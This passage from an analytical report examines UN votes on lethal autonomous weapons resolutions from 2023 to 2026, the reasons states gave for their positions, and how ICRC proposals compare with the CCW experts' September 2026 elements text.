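The opposite happened in 2024, when seven more states voted in the plenary than in the committee. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the five extra yes votes to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

Human Rights Watch presented the 166 yes votes in 2024 as a record and as evidence of "wide and growing state support". The total was a record, 14 higher than in the 2023 plenary vote, but most of the new yes votes came from 17 states that had not voted in 2023. Only four states switched to yes from another position: Mali, which had voted against, and Madagascar, Niger and the United Arab Emirates, which had abstained.

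Seven states moved from yes to abstaining, according to the UN General Assembly's record: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine and Nicaragua. All but Nicaragua lie on or near Russia's western border. Overall, the resolution lost three votes to changed positions, but higher attendance more than made up for them. Fiji, a sponsor in 2023, also abstained in 2024.

In 2025 the pattern reversed. Among the states that took part in the plenary vote, the share in favour rose from 90% to 93%, although the number of yes votes fell from 166 to 164. Seven fewer states took part, and the number that voted against or abstained fell from 18 to 13.

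Some governments changed their votes between 2024 and 2025. The United States and Burundi moved from yes to no, Argentina from yes to abstaining, and Israel from abstaining to no. Eight states that had abstained in 2024 did not abstain in 2025: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Ukraine, India, Syria and Fiji. The United Nations' account of the 2025 vote names only the states that voted against or abstained, so each of the eight either voted yes or was absent. If most of them voted yes, as India did in the committee, the milder text recovered much of the support lost in 2024.

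The 163 votes in favor are not a meaningful change from earlier committee votes. Higher turnout can explain the gain since 2025, and the total is one less than in 2023, when the same number of delegations voted. The number of states that voted against or abstained has also barely changed, from 13 in 2023 to 16, 13 and 14 in the next three votes.

The sponsors won 164 votes for a report in 2023 and 163 for negotiations in 2026. Keeping the total almost unchanged was still some progress, because governments that only wanted to keep the subject under discussion could support a report more easily than negotiations.

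The states voting against the resolution in committee changed more than the vote total did. Only Russia and Belarus opposed it in both 2023 and 2026. The other opponents in 2023, India, Mali and Niger, had stopped voting against it by 2026. Israel, North Korea and the United States, which has the world's largest military budget, were now voting against it.

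## Why did five states vote against, and why did nine abstain?

In November 2025 the United States, Russia and Israel all told the First Committee that they valued the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and voted against that year's resolution because they thought it interfered with those talks. The Russian and Israeli statements appear in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic, unofficial record. These explanations are a good guide to the same governments' votes in October 2026, except on one point. In 2025 all three complained that the sponsors had gone beyond the mandate under which the CCW's experts were still working. The experts had finished by October 2026, so there was no longer an unfinished mandate to protect, but all three voted no again.

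### The United States changes its vote

The United States voted yes in 2024, then no in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 its delegate said that the country strongly supported the expert group and hoped for consensus within the CCW on a future instrument, according to UN Transcripts. The delegate objected to the paragraph that asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", because the parties had not agreed to that wording. The United States also disliked the plan to take the subject up again in 2026, before anyone knew what the Review Conference would decide.

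The point about language was correct, since the experts' mandate covers the elements of an instrument and does not mention negotiations. But it can't be the whole explanation. The delegate also called the two days of consultations in New York "not helpful", although the United States had voted for the resolution that arranged them. When the committee voted separately on the passage about those consultations, only one delegation opposed it. That was probably the United States, since Russia had said it would abstain. In one respect, the 2025 text suited the United States better than its predecessor, because the sponsors had dropped the New York meetings and sent the matter back to the CCW.

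The change of administration explains more. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, describe a shift in American voting across the whole session. The United States demanded votes on texts that the committee had for years passed without a vote, including the main resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. It was the only country to vote against the resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty. It also switched from yes to no on a separate, broader resolution about AI in the military domain. Because it changed so many votes at once, the United States was probably reacting to more than one paragraph.

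In October 2026, the United States proposed a five-year process, which suggests that it was still willing to discuss autonomous weapons, but slowly and without a treaty at the end.

### Russia and Israel

Russia has opposed all four resolutions and has raised the most objections. In 2025 its delegate accused the sponsors of trying again to start negotiations on a binding treaty, although states had not agreed that one was advisable. Russia considers existing humanitarian law sufficient and rejects what it calls artificial bans. It wants only the CCW to handle the subject. The delegate also objected to "subjective" standards such as ethical ones, and to letting campaign groups, academics and companies take part on an equal footing with governments.

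Russia gave this explanation twice because the committee postponed its vote after Austria noticed editing errors in two paragraphs. One correction removed international criminal law from the list of applicable law. By Austria's account, then, that change fixed a mistake and was not a concession.

Russia announced that it would vote against five paragraphs, including those on negotiations and on the next year's agenda, and abstain on six others. One of the five was the opening paragraph, which only recalls the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. The committee kept it by 144 votes to 1, with 9 abstentions, so the one vote against was almost certainly Russia's. Russia abstained on the paragraph affirming that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, and no state voted against it. The Russian delegate argued that human rights law applies only in peacetime. The International Court of Justice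 had rejected that view in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, where it found that the protection of the main human rights covenant does not cease in war.

Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 and has voted no since. Its delegate said in 2025 that the CCW could strike the right balance between military and humanitarian considerations. He or she also objected to the resolution's "prejudgment language", meaning its suggestion that the experts' work would lead to a legal framework, which their mandate did not promise. This complaint is fair about what the sponsors wanted but weaker about what they asked other governments to accept. The resolution mentions future negotiations but leaves the form of the instrument open, so either a declaration or a treaty would satisfy it.

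### North Korea and Belarus

The motives of the other two opponents, North Korea and Belarus, are much less clear. Neither appears on Reaching Critical Will's list of delegations that explained their positions on the 2025 resolution.

North Korea abstained in 2023 and has voted no since 2024. It has not joined the CCW, so a preference for that forum is unlikely to explain its vote. It is interested in the technology, though. AFP reported that North Korea boasted in November 2026 of a new torpedo system that uses AI. It may have voted no to keep its options open, but that is a guess from its behaviour.

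Belarus is a close ally of Russia and has joined it in voting against the autonomous weapons resolution every year. In 2025, however, it abstained on a separate resolution on military AI that Russia opposed. Belarus's delegate complained that the military AI text lacked clear definitions and argued that the CCW's expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission should deal with such questions, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Belarus may hold similar views about the autonomous weapons resolution, but they can't fully explain why it voted against that resolution and only abstained on the military AI one.

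### China's conditional support for a treaty

China has called for a binding treaty but has abstained on every resolution that might bring one closer. Its delegate told the committee in 2025 that states should first agree on the defining characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons and then "negotiate a legally binding international instrument on that basis". Until then, the delegate said, the priority was to protect the expert group from disruption.

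The delegate mainly complained that the text dropped the word "lethal", which it did. The title refers to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but in the preamble the Assembly affirms that international law applies to "autonomous weapons systems". China argued that the sponsors had confused the two and widened the subject. The difference could matter a great deal in a treaty. If "lethal" meant "designed to kill people", the rules might not cover a drone built to attack fuel tanks or vehicles. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had apparently been looking for propane tanks.

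Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's position to AFP as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". According to Excélsior, she said China favours a binding instrument only once conditions have matured. China has not said who would decide when they have. It can thus side with the many countries that want a treaty while remaining free to develop the weapons.

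China's own definition adds to the doubt. In a 2018 position paper for the CCW's experts, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind, including the absence of human control throughout the operation and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it had started. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so a binding treaty limited to such weapons could still leave almost every real programme unaffected.

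The October 2026 vote was a fair test of China's stated condition. The month before, the CCW's parties had agreed by consensus on a text that included a characterisation of these weapons. China is a party and did not block the text, but it still abstained in New York. One innocent explanation is that a government can accept a working description in a draft without considering the definition settled. China may also have objected to the wording of the new resolution, as it had the year before. Still, it is hard to say what would make conditions ripe if a text agreed by all 128 parties did not.

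China's caution seems specific to autonomous weapons. When the plenary voted on military AI in December 2025, the United Nations named five states that voted against and five that abstained, and China was in neither group.

### The other abstainers and India

Iran gave two reasons for abstaining in 2025, both close to China's. It said that the resolution did not define its subject clearly and seemed to extend it from lethal autonomous weapons to autonomous weapons in general, and that the CCW's expert group was the right place for the discussion. Iran has not joined the CCW, so it was defending a forum where it can speak as an observer but cannot take part in decisions.

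Saudi Arabia has abstained every year and did not explain its vote in 2025. No motive can be established from that.

Argentina, Nicaragua, Poland and Türkiye are likely candidates for the six unnamed abstainers of 2026, because they abstained in the previous plenary vote, in December 2025, along with China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. A month before that vote, Poland and Türkiye had joined a statement that the United Kingdom delivered for 15 countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The group welcomed the request to the experts to finish their work but insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW and "not prejudge the nature of their outcome". Most of the group did not abstain in the plenary, and none voted against. States with the same reservations therefore voted differently, and an abstention need not signal a deep disagreement with the states that voted yes.

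India's votes show how much the wording can matter. It voted no in 2023 and yes in 2025, while still holding that the subject belongs in the CCW. Its delegate repeated in 2025 that the experts should balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", words that Russia or Israel could have used. India also abstained on the paragraph about human rights law, which it considered outside the committee's business. It could support the whole text because the sponsors had directed their request to the CCW. India was not among the five opponents in October 2026, when the request had become a call to negotiate.

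The 2025 text gained India's support but lost that of the United States, although both governments wanted to keep the matter in Geneva. India read the paragraph on future negotiations as allowing for an open outcome, but the United States disagreed.

### Is existing law enough?

A serious argument supports Russia's claim that no new rules are needed. The law of armed conflict requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whether they fire a rifle or launch a self-targeting drone. If soldiers cannot meet those duties with a weapon, using it is already illegal. Special rules for today's machines could be out of date within a few years, and governments might treat anything a new treaty did not mention as permitted.

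Supporters of a treaty reply that these duties don't settle how much the person who activates an autonomous weapon must know about what it will hit for the attack to be lawful. Governments that all accept the existing law disagree on this. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued in November 2026 that machines cannot make the complex judgments the law requires, and that objects cannot "be held accountable when things go wrong", according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*.

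Some supporters think autonomous weapons should meet ethical standards as well as legal ones. After voting for the first resolution in 2023, Egypt's delegate said an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations. Russia rejects ethical standards of this kind as too subjective to guide the talks. Improving the weapons would not settle that disagreement, because Egypt's objection would apply even to a weapon that complied perfectly with the law.

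The reply is stronger on the law, because states have often agreed on specific rules for weapons that general principles already covered, as they did in the protocol on blinding lasers. Russia itself accepts this method for outer space, where international law also already applies. At the same meeting in November 2025, its delegate called for immediate negotiations on a binding instrument to prevent an arms race there.

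### The right forum, and the missing definition

The most widely shared objection is that the CCW is the better forum. The convention includes the main military powers, and its experts have done years of technical and legal work. A strict treaty without those powers might change nothing on the battlefield. A second set of talks could also give reluctant governments an excuse to stop cooperating in the first.

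The United States wants agreement on autonomous weapons to come from a forum that works by consensus, where a single country can stop an agreement. The Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body, has the same rule. Ireland told the First Committee in 2025 that the conference had been unable to negotiate for almost 30 years, and Austria complained of "consensus, interpreted as a veto". In the same debate, the US delegate himself described the UN Disarmament Commission, another consensus body, as paralysed, with only two agreed outcomes in 26 years of annual meetings.

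The CCW is in better shape than either of those bodies. On 5 September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that its 128 parties had reached consensus on the experts' text (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The parties can therefore agree on what an instrument might contain, though it is harder for them to agree on whether to negotiate one.

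The argument that the CCW is the proper forum is a weak reason to vote against the resolution. In 2025 the Assembly addressed its request to the CCW's own parties, and the 15 countries in the British-led group insisted on the CCW without voting no. Russia had a somewhat better point when it objected to a standing item on the Assembly's agenda, since the annual debate does put pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva. The sponsors would hardly deny that they partly intended this.

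China and Iran put more weight on the lack of a definition. Negotiators can't sensibly ban a class of weapons until they have defined it. A broad definition could cover the guns that warships have used against missiles for decades, while a narrow one could exempt every new drone. Governments might also sign the same text with different weapons in mind, and the treaty would then fail at the first dispute.

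But negotiators can settle definitions as they negotiate, when they know which rules will depend on them. A government might accept a broad definition for a duty to test weapons but only a narrow one for a ban. If agreement on the definition has to come first, any party to the CCW can postpone the negotiations indefinitely by withholding its consent. The September text also greatly weakened the argument for defining terms first, because it gave the parties a characterisation to start from. The remaining concern, that the Assembly and the CCW should use the same terms, is narrower and more reasonable.

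### Could machines make war more precise?

Russia told the committee that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators and reduce "the probability of errors and miscalculations". If they do make fewer mistakes, a ban would result in more deaths. This is the only argument against new rules that appeals to the protection of civilians, as the campaign for them does. A machine does not panic, tire or want revenge. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway, while a machine can hold fire until it has identified the target, because only the machine is at risk.

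Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch replied in *Excélsior* that people tolerate the errors of imperfect technology in daily life, but that an error on the battlefield can be fatal. That alone does not answer the argument, because human errors can be fatal too. The relevant comparison is between human and machine error rates, and Russia gave the committee no figures for either.

A better reply is that hitting a target is different from choosing it. Software that keeps a drone locked on to a tank that a person has picked makes the attack more accurate, but such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. If the software also chooses the target, it can accurately hit the wrong one. It may recognise the outline of a truck but fail to detect that the people around it are trying to surrender. The argument from precision is therefore strongest for weapons that a treaty might not cover and for defensive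 systems that fire at missiles far from civilians, and weakest for weapons that select people.

The evidence from Ukraine is too limited to decide the matter. One stray strike in Zaporizhzhia is a poor basis for estimating how often such weapons err, and remotely piloted drones also kill bystanders.

### Rivals and sovereignty

Fear of falling behind a rival probably matters more than several of the reasons the three opponents gave for their 2025 votes, though none of them mentioned it. Russia and other leading developers, such as the United States, want more freedom to develop these weapons, according to the American public radio station WAMC.

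Jamming defeats drones that need a pilot, so an army that gives up self-targeting drones may lose to one that keeps them. Inspectors would struggle to catch cheating, since the forbidden drones can look exactly like permitted ones. If a rival cheated, a government that obeyed the treaty would be worse off than if it had never joined.

Recent experience with landmines supports this view. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all border Russia, which never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and all five decided to leave it. Lithuania's delegate told the committee in 2025 that his country could not accept "unilateral constraints that would undermine its self-defense". These governments have a record of supporting humanitarian law, but they concluded that a one-sided ban was too dangerous.

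The campaign replies that the advantage would not last. Stop Killer Robots warns that autonomous weapons are fairly cheap to make and could therefore multiply quickly, *Excélsior* reported. The countries with the largest conventional forces may then have the most to lose, because small states and armed groups could threaten expensive ships and vehicles with cheap drones. A shared limit could therefore serve the great powers' interests. Türk said governments should curb the spread of such weapons to protect their own populations.

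This reply works well for an agreement that the main rivals join. It does not resolve what a country on Russia's border should do if Russia stays out, and nobody can yet promise such a country reliable inspections. No other argument against new rules is as hard to answer as the one about rivals.

When the United States explained its 2025 vote on the military AI resolution, it objected that UN decisions about the direction of AI would hold back innovation and amount to "a gross violation of national sovereignty", as Bjertén and Varella reported. Its explanation of its vote on autonomous weapons contained no such objection. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the American position on military AI with President Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence".

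Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument would be that a government should decide which weapons to build because its own citizens hold it responsible for their defence. Foreign majorities that will not have to fight its wars should have no say. On this view, a treaty can harm even a country that refuses to join it, by making its weapons look illegitimate and limiting what its allies may do alongside it.

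A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The United States relied on this principle in 2025, when it told the committee that joining a treaty, staying out or withdrawing was a matter of "sovereign rights". States that stay out do face political pressure, but governments routinely put such pressure on one another, and it doesn't remove a state's right to refuse.

### How much of the world's military power voted no?

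The five opponents cast 2.8% of the 177 votes and abstentions, but three of them, the United States, Russia and Israel, accounted for 44% of the world's military spending in 2024. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated the world total at $2,718 billion, including $997 billion by the United States, about $149 billion by Russia and $46.5 billion by Israel. SIPRI has no usable figure for North Korea, and the Belarusian budget is too small to change the result.

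The five opponents and nine abstainers made up 7.9% of the states taking part but accounted for at least 59% of world military spending in 2024, or roughly $1,595 billion. That total includes the three abstainers named in the press, China (about $314 billion), Saudi Arabia (about $80 billion) and Iran (about $8 billion), but not the other six. If Poland and Türkiye were among those six, the share would be about 61%. This share changes by a few points from year to year.

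The United States accounts for most of the opponents' share of world military spending. The other four together account for only about 7%. In 2024, when the United States still voted yes, the three states that voted no were Russia and two isolated allies, with a combined share of around 6%. The number of opponents has risen only from three to five since then, but they now include the country with the world's largest military.

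Spending is only a rough measure of who can build these weapons. An aircraft carrier adds billions to a budget but has little to do with autonomy, and the computer inside the Zaporizhzhia drone cost a few hundred dollars.

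## What rules do the supporters want, and how far do they agree?

Most governments that want new rules on autonomous weapons would ban some of the weapons and restrict how armies use the rest. They agree less about which weapons to ban, and some are not sure that the rules should be binding.

### The case for new rules

The ICRC calls some autonomous weapons "unpredictable". AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains why by contrasting them with a bullet, which follows a predictable path from the gun. The law of armed conflict requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. Supporters of new rules doubt that anyone can do this properly without knowing what the weapon will hit, where, and when.

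The same lack of knowledge endangers civilians. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while the army is using it, but the law protects it again once it carries only civilians. A person watching the bus might notice the change, but a weapon that recognises buses by their shape would not, and might attack it hours after the soldiers got off.

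If the weapon then kills the passengers, it may be hard to hold anyone to account. Panama's delegate told the experts in Geneva that human control is necessary for establishing who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon leads to a war crime, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The gap in the law is limited, because a state remains responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon. But to convict an individual of a war crime, prosecutors usually have to prove what he or she intended or knew, which is difficult if the accused launched a weapon without knowing what it would hit.

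Supporters also worry about who will get the weapons. The ICRC expects that police and other security forces might use autonomous weapons built to target soldiers. Human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and a machine that fires when it detects a person could hardly meet that standard. Armed groups and criminals might acquire the weapons too. Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued that banning autonomous weapons that target people would be the most effective way to curb this spread, Common Dreams reported.

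Türk's main objection, like Egypt's, is moral. He said a machine should never have the power to decide whether a person lives, because it cannot understand the value of a life.

### A ban for some weapons, limits for the rest

The supporters want what diplomats call a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable in any circumstances and regulate the rest. A navy could keep the guns that defend its ships against missiles. It would be very reluctant to give up these guns, and they rarely endanger civilians. This makes the approach easier to accept than a ban on every autonomous weapon, which few governments now ask for.

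The ICRC has proposed two prohibitions. One would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, which Excélsior describes as those whose effects users cannot adequately foresee or control. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep a paragraph in the experts' draft that banned the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It regards this ban as a way to apply existing law, which forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

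The other prohibition would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC suggested a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The suggested ban would also cover weapons with a target profile that represents people in some other way, such as a drone that searches camera images for human figures. It would not cover a drone that looks for tanks, even though the drone will probably kill the crew of any tank it hits, because its target profile describes a vehicle.

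This ban would go further than existing law, and the ICRC defends it mainly by describing what happens in battle. The law forbids attacking soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and it forbids giving "no quarter", or fighting so as to leave no survivors. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking these rules. Even if software could one day recognise raised hands, it could still miss soldiers who surrender in other ways or are too badly hurt to make any gesture.

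The ICRC wants limits on how armies use all other autonomous weapons. The most important limit would allow these weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Under the law of armed conflict, an object can also become a military objective by its location, purpose or use. A school, for example, is a military objective only while soldiers are fighting from it, and it may be full of children again the next week. The ICRC would exclude such targets because their status is much more likely to change between the launch and the strike.

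The remaining limits concern how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover and how many attacks it may carry out. They keep the situation close to the one the user assessed before launch. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes will probably find what its user expected, while one that searches a province for a day may not. The ICRC has not proposed figures. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the experts that the details will vary from case to case and that armed forces already apply such limits to their autonomous weapons. Without figures, the limits would suit many different weapons, but a government could also set them so loosely that they made no difference.

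In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots endorses a ban on weapons that target people but warns that the talks have focused too much on compliance with existing law. It wants "meaningful human control" to be a requirement in its own right.

### What the CCW's parties agreed on in September

The CCW's experts wrote their elements text over three years and 30 days of formal meetings, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The last session was due to end on Friday 4 September 2026. That afternoon the chair proposed to "stop the clock", which means continuing past the deadline, and the group adopted its report by consensus early on Saturday. The text is not binding. According to the United Nations transcript of that Friday, Türkiye put on record that the word "must" in the text refers only to obligations each state already has.

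The text begins with a "characterisation" of the weapons, a word diplomats preferred to "definition" because it leaves more room for later changes. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, describes them as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The experts kept that core idea. On the final day the chair explained that the group understood the test to be what a system can do, and that it had not adopted proposals based on the system's purpose or primary function. A drone built mainly for piloted flight can therefore count as an autonomous weapon if it can also find and attack targets by itself.

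This reading also settles much of the argument about whether "lethal" covers only weapons designed to kill people. Under the December draft, a weapon used only to destroy objects could still fit the characterisation. The chair's emphasis on capability supports the same conclusion, so a drone that looks for fuel tanks would be covered.

But the experts also added a sentence about a "specific group of targets", which was not in the December draft. The chair explained that the phrase refers to targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles. A weapon sent against such a group apparently falls outside the characterisation. A weapon is still covered if its users give it only a category, such as "any tank", and it selects among the tanks it finds. The distinction is sensible, but armies could exploit it. A commander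 who has seen a convoy enter a forest might claim to have identified the group, although a drone sent after it may find other vehicles there. Colombia asked states to keep the chair's explanations with the text in any later talks, probably to prevent the sentence from becoming a loophole.

The experts argued hardest about the human role. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and in September the chair changed this to "control and human judgment". In the new wording, "human" no longer clearly applies to control. Israel supported the change. Its delegate said the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates, whereas people can also exercise judgment when they design it, plan the mission or decide to switch it on. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from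 1 September, Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgment".

The ICRC's position was closer to Israel's than one might expect. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the experts that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A soldier, for example, cannot control a shell in flight but can choose where and when to fire it. The remaining dispute is about how much a person must know and restrict in advance. The ICRC wanted every measure in the draft to be compulsory, while Canada thought states should be able to choose among them according to the circumstances.

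Italy's delegate explained the following week that the adopted text lets people exercise control directly or indirectly, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Bangladesh had warned that the word "indirectly" could reduce human involvement to a formality. A government could argue that an engineer's choices years before a battle count as indirect control. The text makes that argument harder by linking control to compliance with the law in actual use, but does not rule it out.

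The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. The December draft banned the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. It also banned using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. Human Rights Watch says the adopted text still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But Brazil complained that the experts had diluted the prohibitions and failed to recognise the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited, a ban the ICRC had called essential.

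The rest of the text covers a weapon's whole life, from development to investigations after something goes wrong. It includes legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would be lawful, and measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

### What the last session removed

The text shrank in several steps. The draft report that the chair circulated on 7 July no longer included an earlier limit to military targets, and the ICRC asked for its return. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the chair then published new suggestions on the characterisation on 31 August and a revised draft on 3 September.

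In the revised draft, the chair deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring autonomous weapons that soldiers cannot use lawfully. He told the group that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might have weakened duties states already had, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to cover transfers, because weapons can be diverted to other users after a sale.

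Negotiators made further cuts on the last day and night. Human Rights Watch lists the references they removed and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

One clause cut since December applied the prohibitions and requirements to the design and development of the weapons as well as their use. Without it, the text puts most of the burden on the soldiers who receive the finished weapon, and they can't add an off switch that the manufacturer left out. Legal reviews remain and may catch some problems before a weapon reaches the army, but they come after the main design choices.

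Another cut removed the December draft's requirement that a responsible chain of command give "due regard" to ethical considerations. The phrase was vague and would have been hard to enforce, but it gave moral objections such as Türk's a basis in the text.

The experts also removed four technical requirements from the July draft, which said autonomous weapons had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A weapon is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what it did, and explainable if they can find out why. The chair noted on 3 September that some delegations did not accept these as established legal terms. He tried to save the paragraph by defining them, but they were removed within the next two days. Brazil said that every earlier version of the rolling text had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December draft does not. Their removal matters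 for investigations. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, investigators had to infer from code in recovered computers what the drone had been looking for.

Finally, the experts narrowed the range of law the text refers to. An earlier draft required users to comply with "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Israel objected that this would bring in obligations from other areas of law. Bangladesh wanted to keep the wording because human rights law and international criminal law may also apply. Human Rights Watch says the final text covers only humanitarian law. The chair and Brazil described part of the text with a slightly wider phrase, international law applicable in armed conflict. Governments that believe human rights law continues to apply in wartime could still interpret that phrase to include it.

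Some practical safeguards were also missing. France's delegate named legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Both matter because an army can update software overnight, and the software may keep learning after its release. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to work out when and how states should review modifications.

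### A diluted text, or enough to start from?

Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment. A Lieber Institute commentary concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law. If that is right, a treaty based on the text alone would change very little, because states would again be promising not to use weapons they are already forbidden to use.

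Many of the governments that lost provisions they wanted are still willing to negotiate on the basis of the text. On 3 September, Switzerland called the chair's draft the minimum it needed, and Brazil said further dilution would be untenable. The experts then diluted the draft further, and both countries joined the consensus. A week later, Brazil described the result as a "solid set of elements" and Switzerland called it a viable basis. Austria, Mexico, New Zealand and Cuba made similar statements, though each also listed regrets, according to the United Nations.

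They had good reasons to change their tone. All 128 parties, including Russia, the United States and China, had accepted a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, and a structure of prohibitions and regulations. Negotiators could start from there and try to fill the gaps later. Mexico argued that the disagreements were useful because they showed which points still needed rules. Human Rights Watch also considers the text a sufficient foundation, although five days earlier it had urged states to accept nothing weaker than the draft as it then stood.

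The weakness of this plan is that the CCW would negotiate under the same consensus rule, so a government that got a provision deleted in September could also keep it out of a treaty. The supporters would need to persuade the objecting governments in the next round or negotiate somewhere with different rules.

The governments also disagree on whether the text has two tiers. Spain and France said it does, while Cuba complained that the two-tier approach was missing. Both descriptions are defensible, because the text has two tiers but the upper one bans only what existing law bans.

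### Three weapons under both sets of rules

The ICRC's proposals and the elements text lead to the same result for some weapons and opposite results for others. The comparison below assumes states made each set of rules binding.

| Weapon | ICRC proposals | Elements text |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-missile gun on a ship | Allowed, with limits | Allowed if the crew can use it lawfully |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Allowed against military radars, with limits | Allowed against any radar that is a lawful target |
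| Drone that targets people | Banned | Allowed if its users can comply with humanitarian law |

Both the ICRC's proposals and the elements text would allow a frigate to use a gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires at them automatically, even though the elements text classes it as an autonomous weapon because it can select and attack targets by itself. The ICRC's proposals would allow it because missiles are military by nature and the gun covers only the area around the ship while the crew leaves it on, provided that the crew can foresee its effects, for example by keeping it off near busy air routes. Singapore used air defence to argue against a draft requirement that people be able to act on their judgment throughout an operation, because a missile arrives within seconds, which leaves no time to think.

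The two sets of rules would differ if the crew let the same gun fire automatically at small boats. A fishing boat that carries attackers is a military objective only because of how it is being used. The ICRC would leave it to a person to decide whether a boat is being used that way, while the elements text contains no such limit.

If a loitering munition searches only for the signals of air-defence radars, its targets are military by nature. The ICRC would still limit where and for how long it operates, because the radar may stand next to a hospital that the munition's user does not know about. The elements text would also require users to assess the likely effects, but it would give them more freedom to decide which limits to set.

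The main difference would matter for a target such as an airport radar that an air force uses to guide fighter jets. The radar may be a lawful target for as long as that use lasts. The ICRC's limit would still forbid sending an autonomous weapon against it, while the elements text would not. The elements text might not even cover the weapon. If the commander has identified three particular radars and sends the munition against only those, they could count as a "specific group of targets", and the munition would then fall outside the text's characterisation for that attack.

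The ICRC's proposal and the elements text differ most on drones that search for people. Suppose a drone flies over a trench line from which all civilians have fled, and attacks any human figure it detects. The ICRC would ban the drone, including its development. Under the elements text, its users would have to show that they could respect the law, including the protection of wounded and surrendering soldiers. The ICRC thinks they almost never could, but a government that disagreed could judge for itself, probably in secret during a war.

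According to Ukrainian officials, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks, so the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would not have covered it. The ICRC's less well-known demand, to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, would have covered it, because a propane tank at a petrol station is at most a military objective by use. Under the elements text, Russia could claim that Ukraine's army was using the station, and investigators would have to disprove that.

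### 163, 98 and 76

Three numbers appear in accounts of how many states support new rules, and each answers a different question.

The 163 states voted in October for negotiations on an instrument, which could be a declaration or a treaty.

The figure of 98 comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the Geneva conference in November. Support for a binding instrument is a higher bar than support for the resolution. Africanews reported at the end of the conference that around 100 countries had backed "the need to regulate" these weapons. These are probably the same states, but the description is looser, because a government can favour regulation without wanting a treaty.

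By 4 September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm. It counted 46 states by the end of 2025, most of which had joined a statement led by Brazil. Another 26 followed in March 2026, when the African members of the CCW made a joint statement, and four more in September. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention.

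All 76 took that position before the final cuts to the text, when they endorsed versions dated between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. The number therefore does not show how many accept the adopted version as a basis. Several have confirmed that they do, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa.

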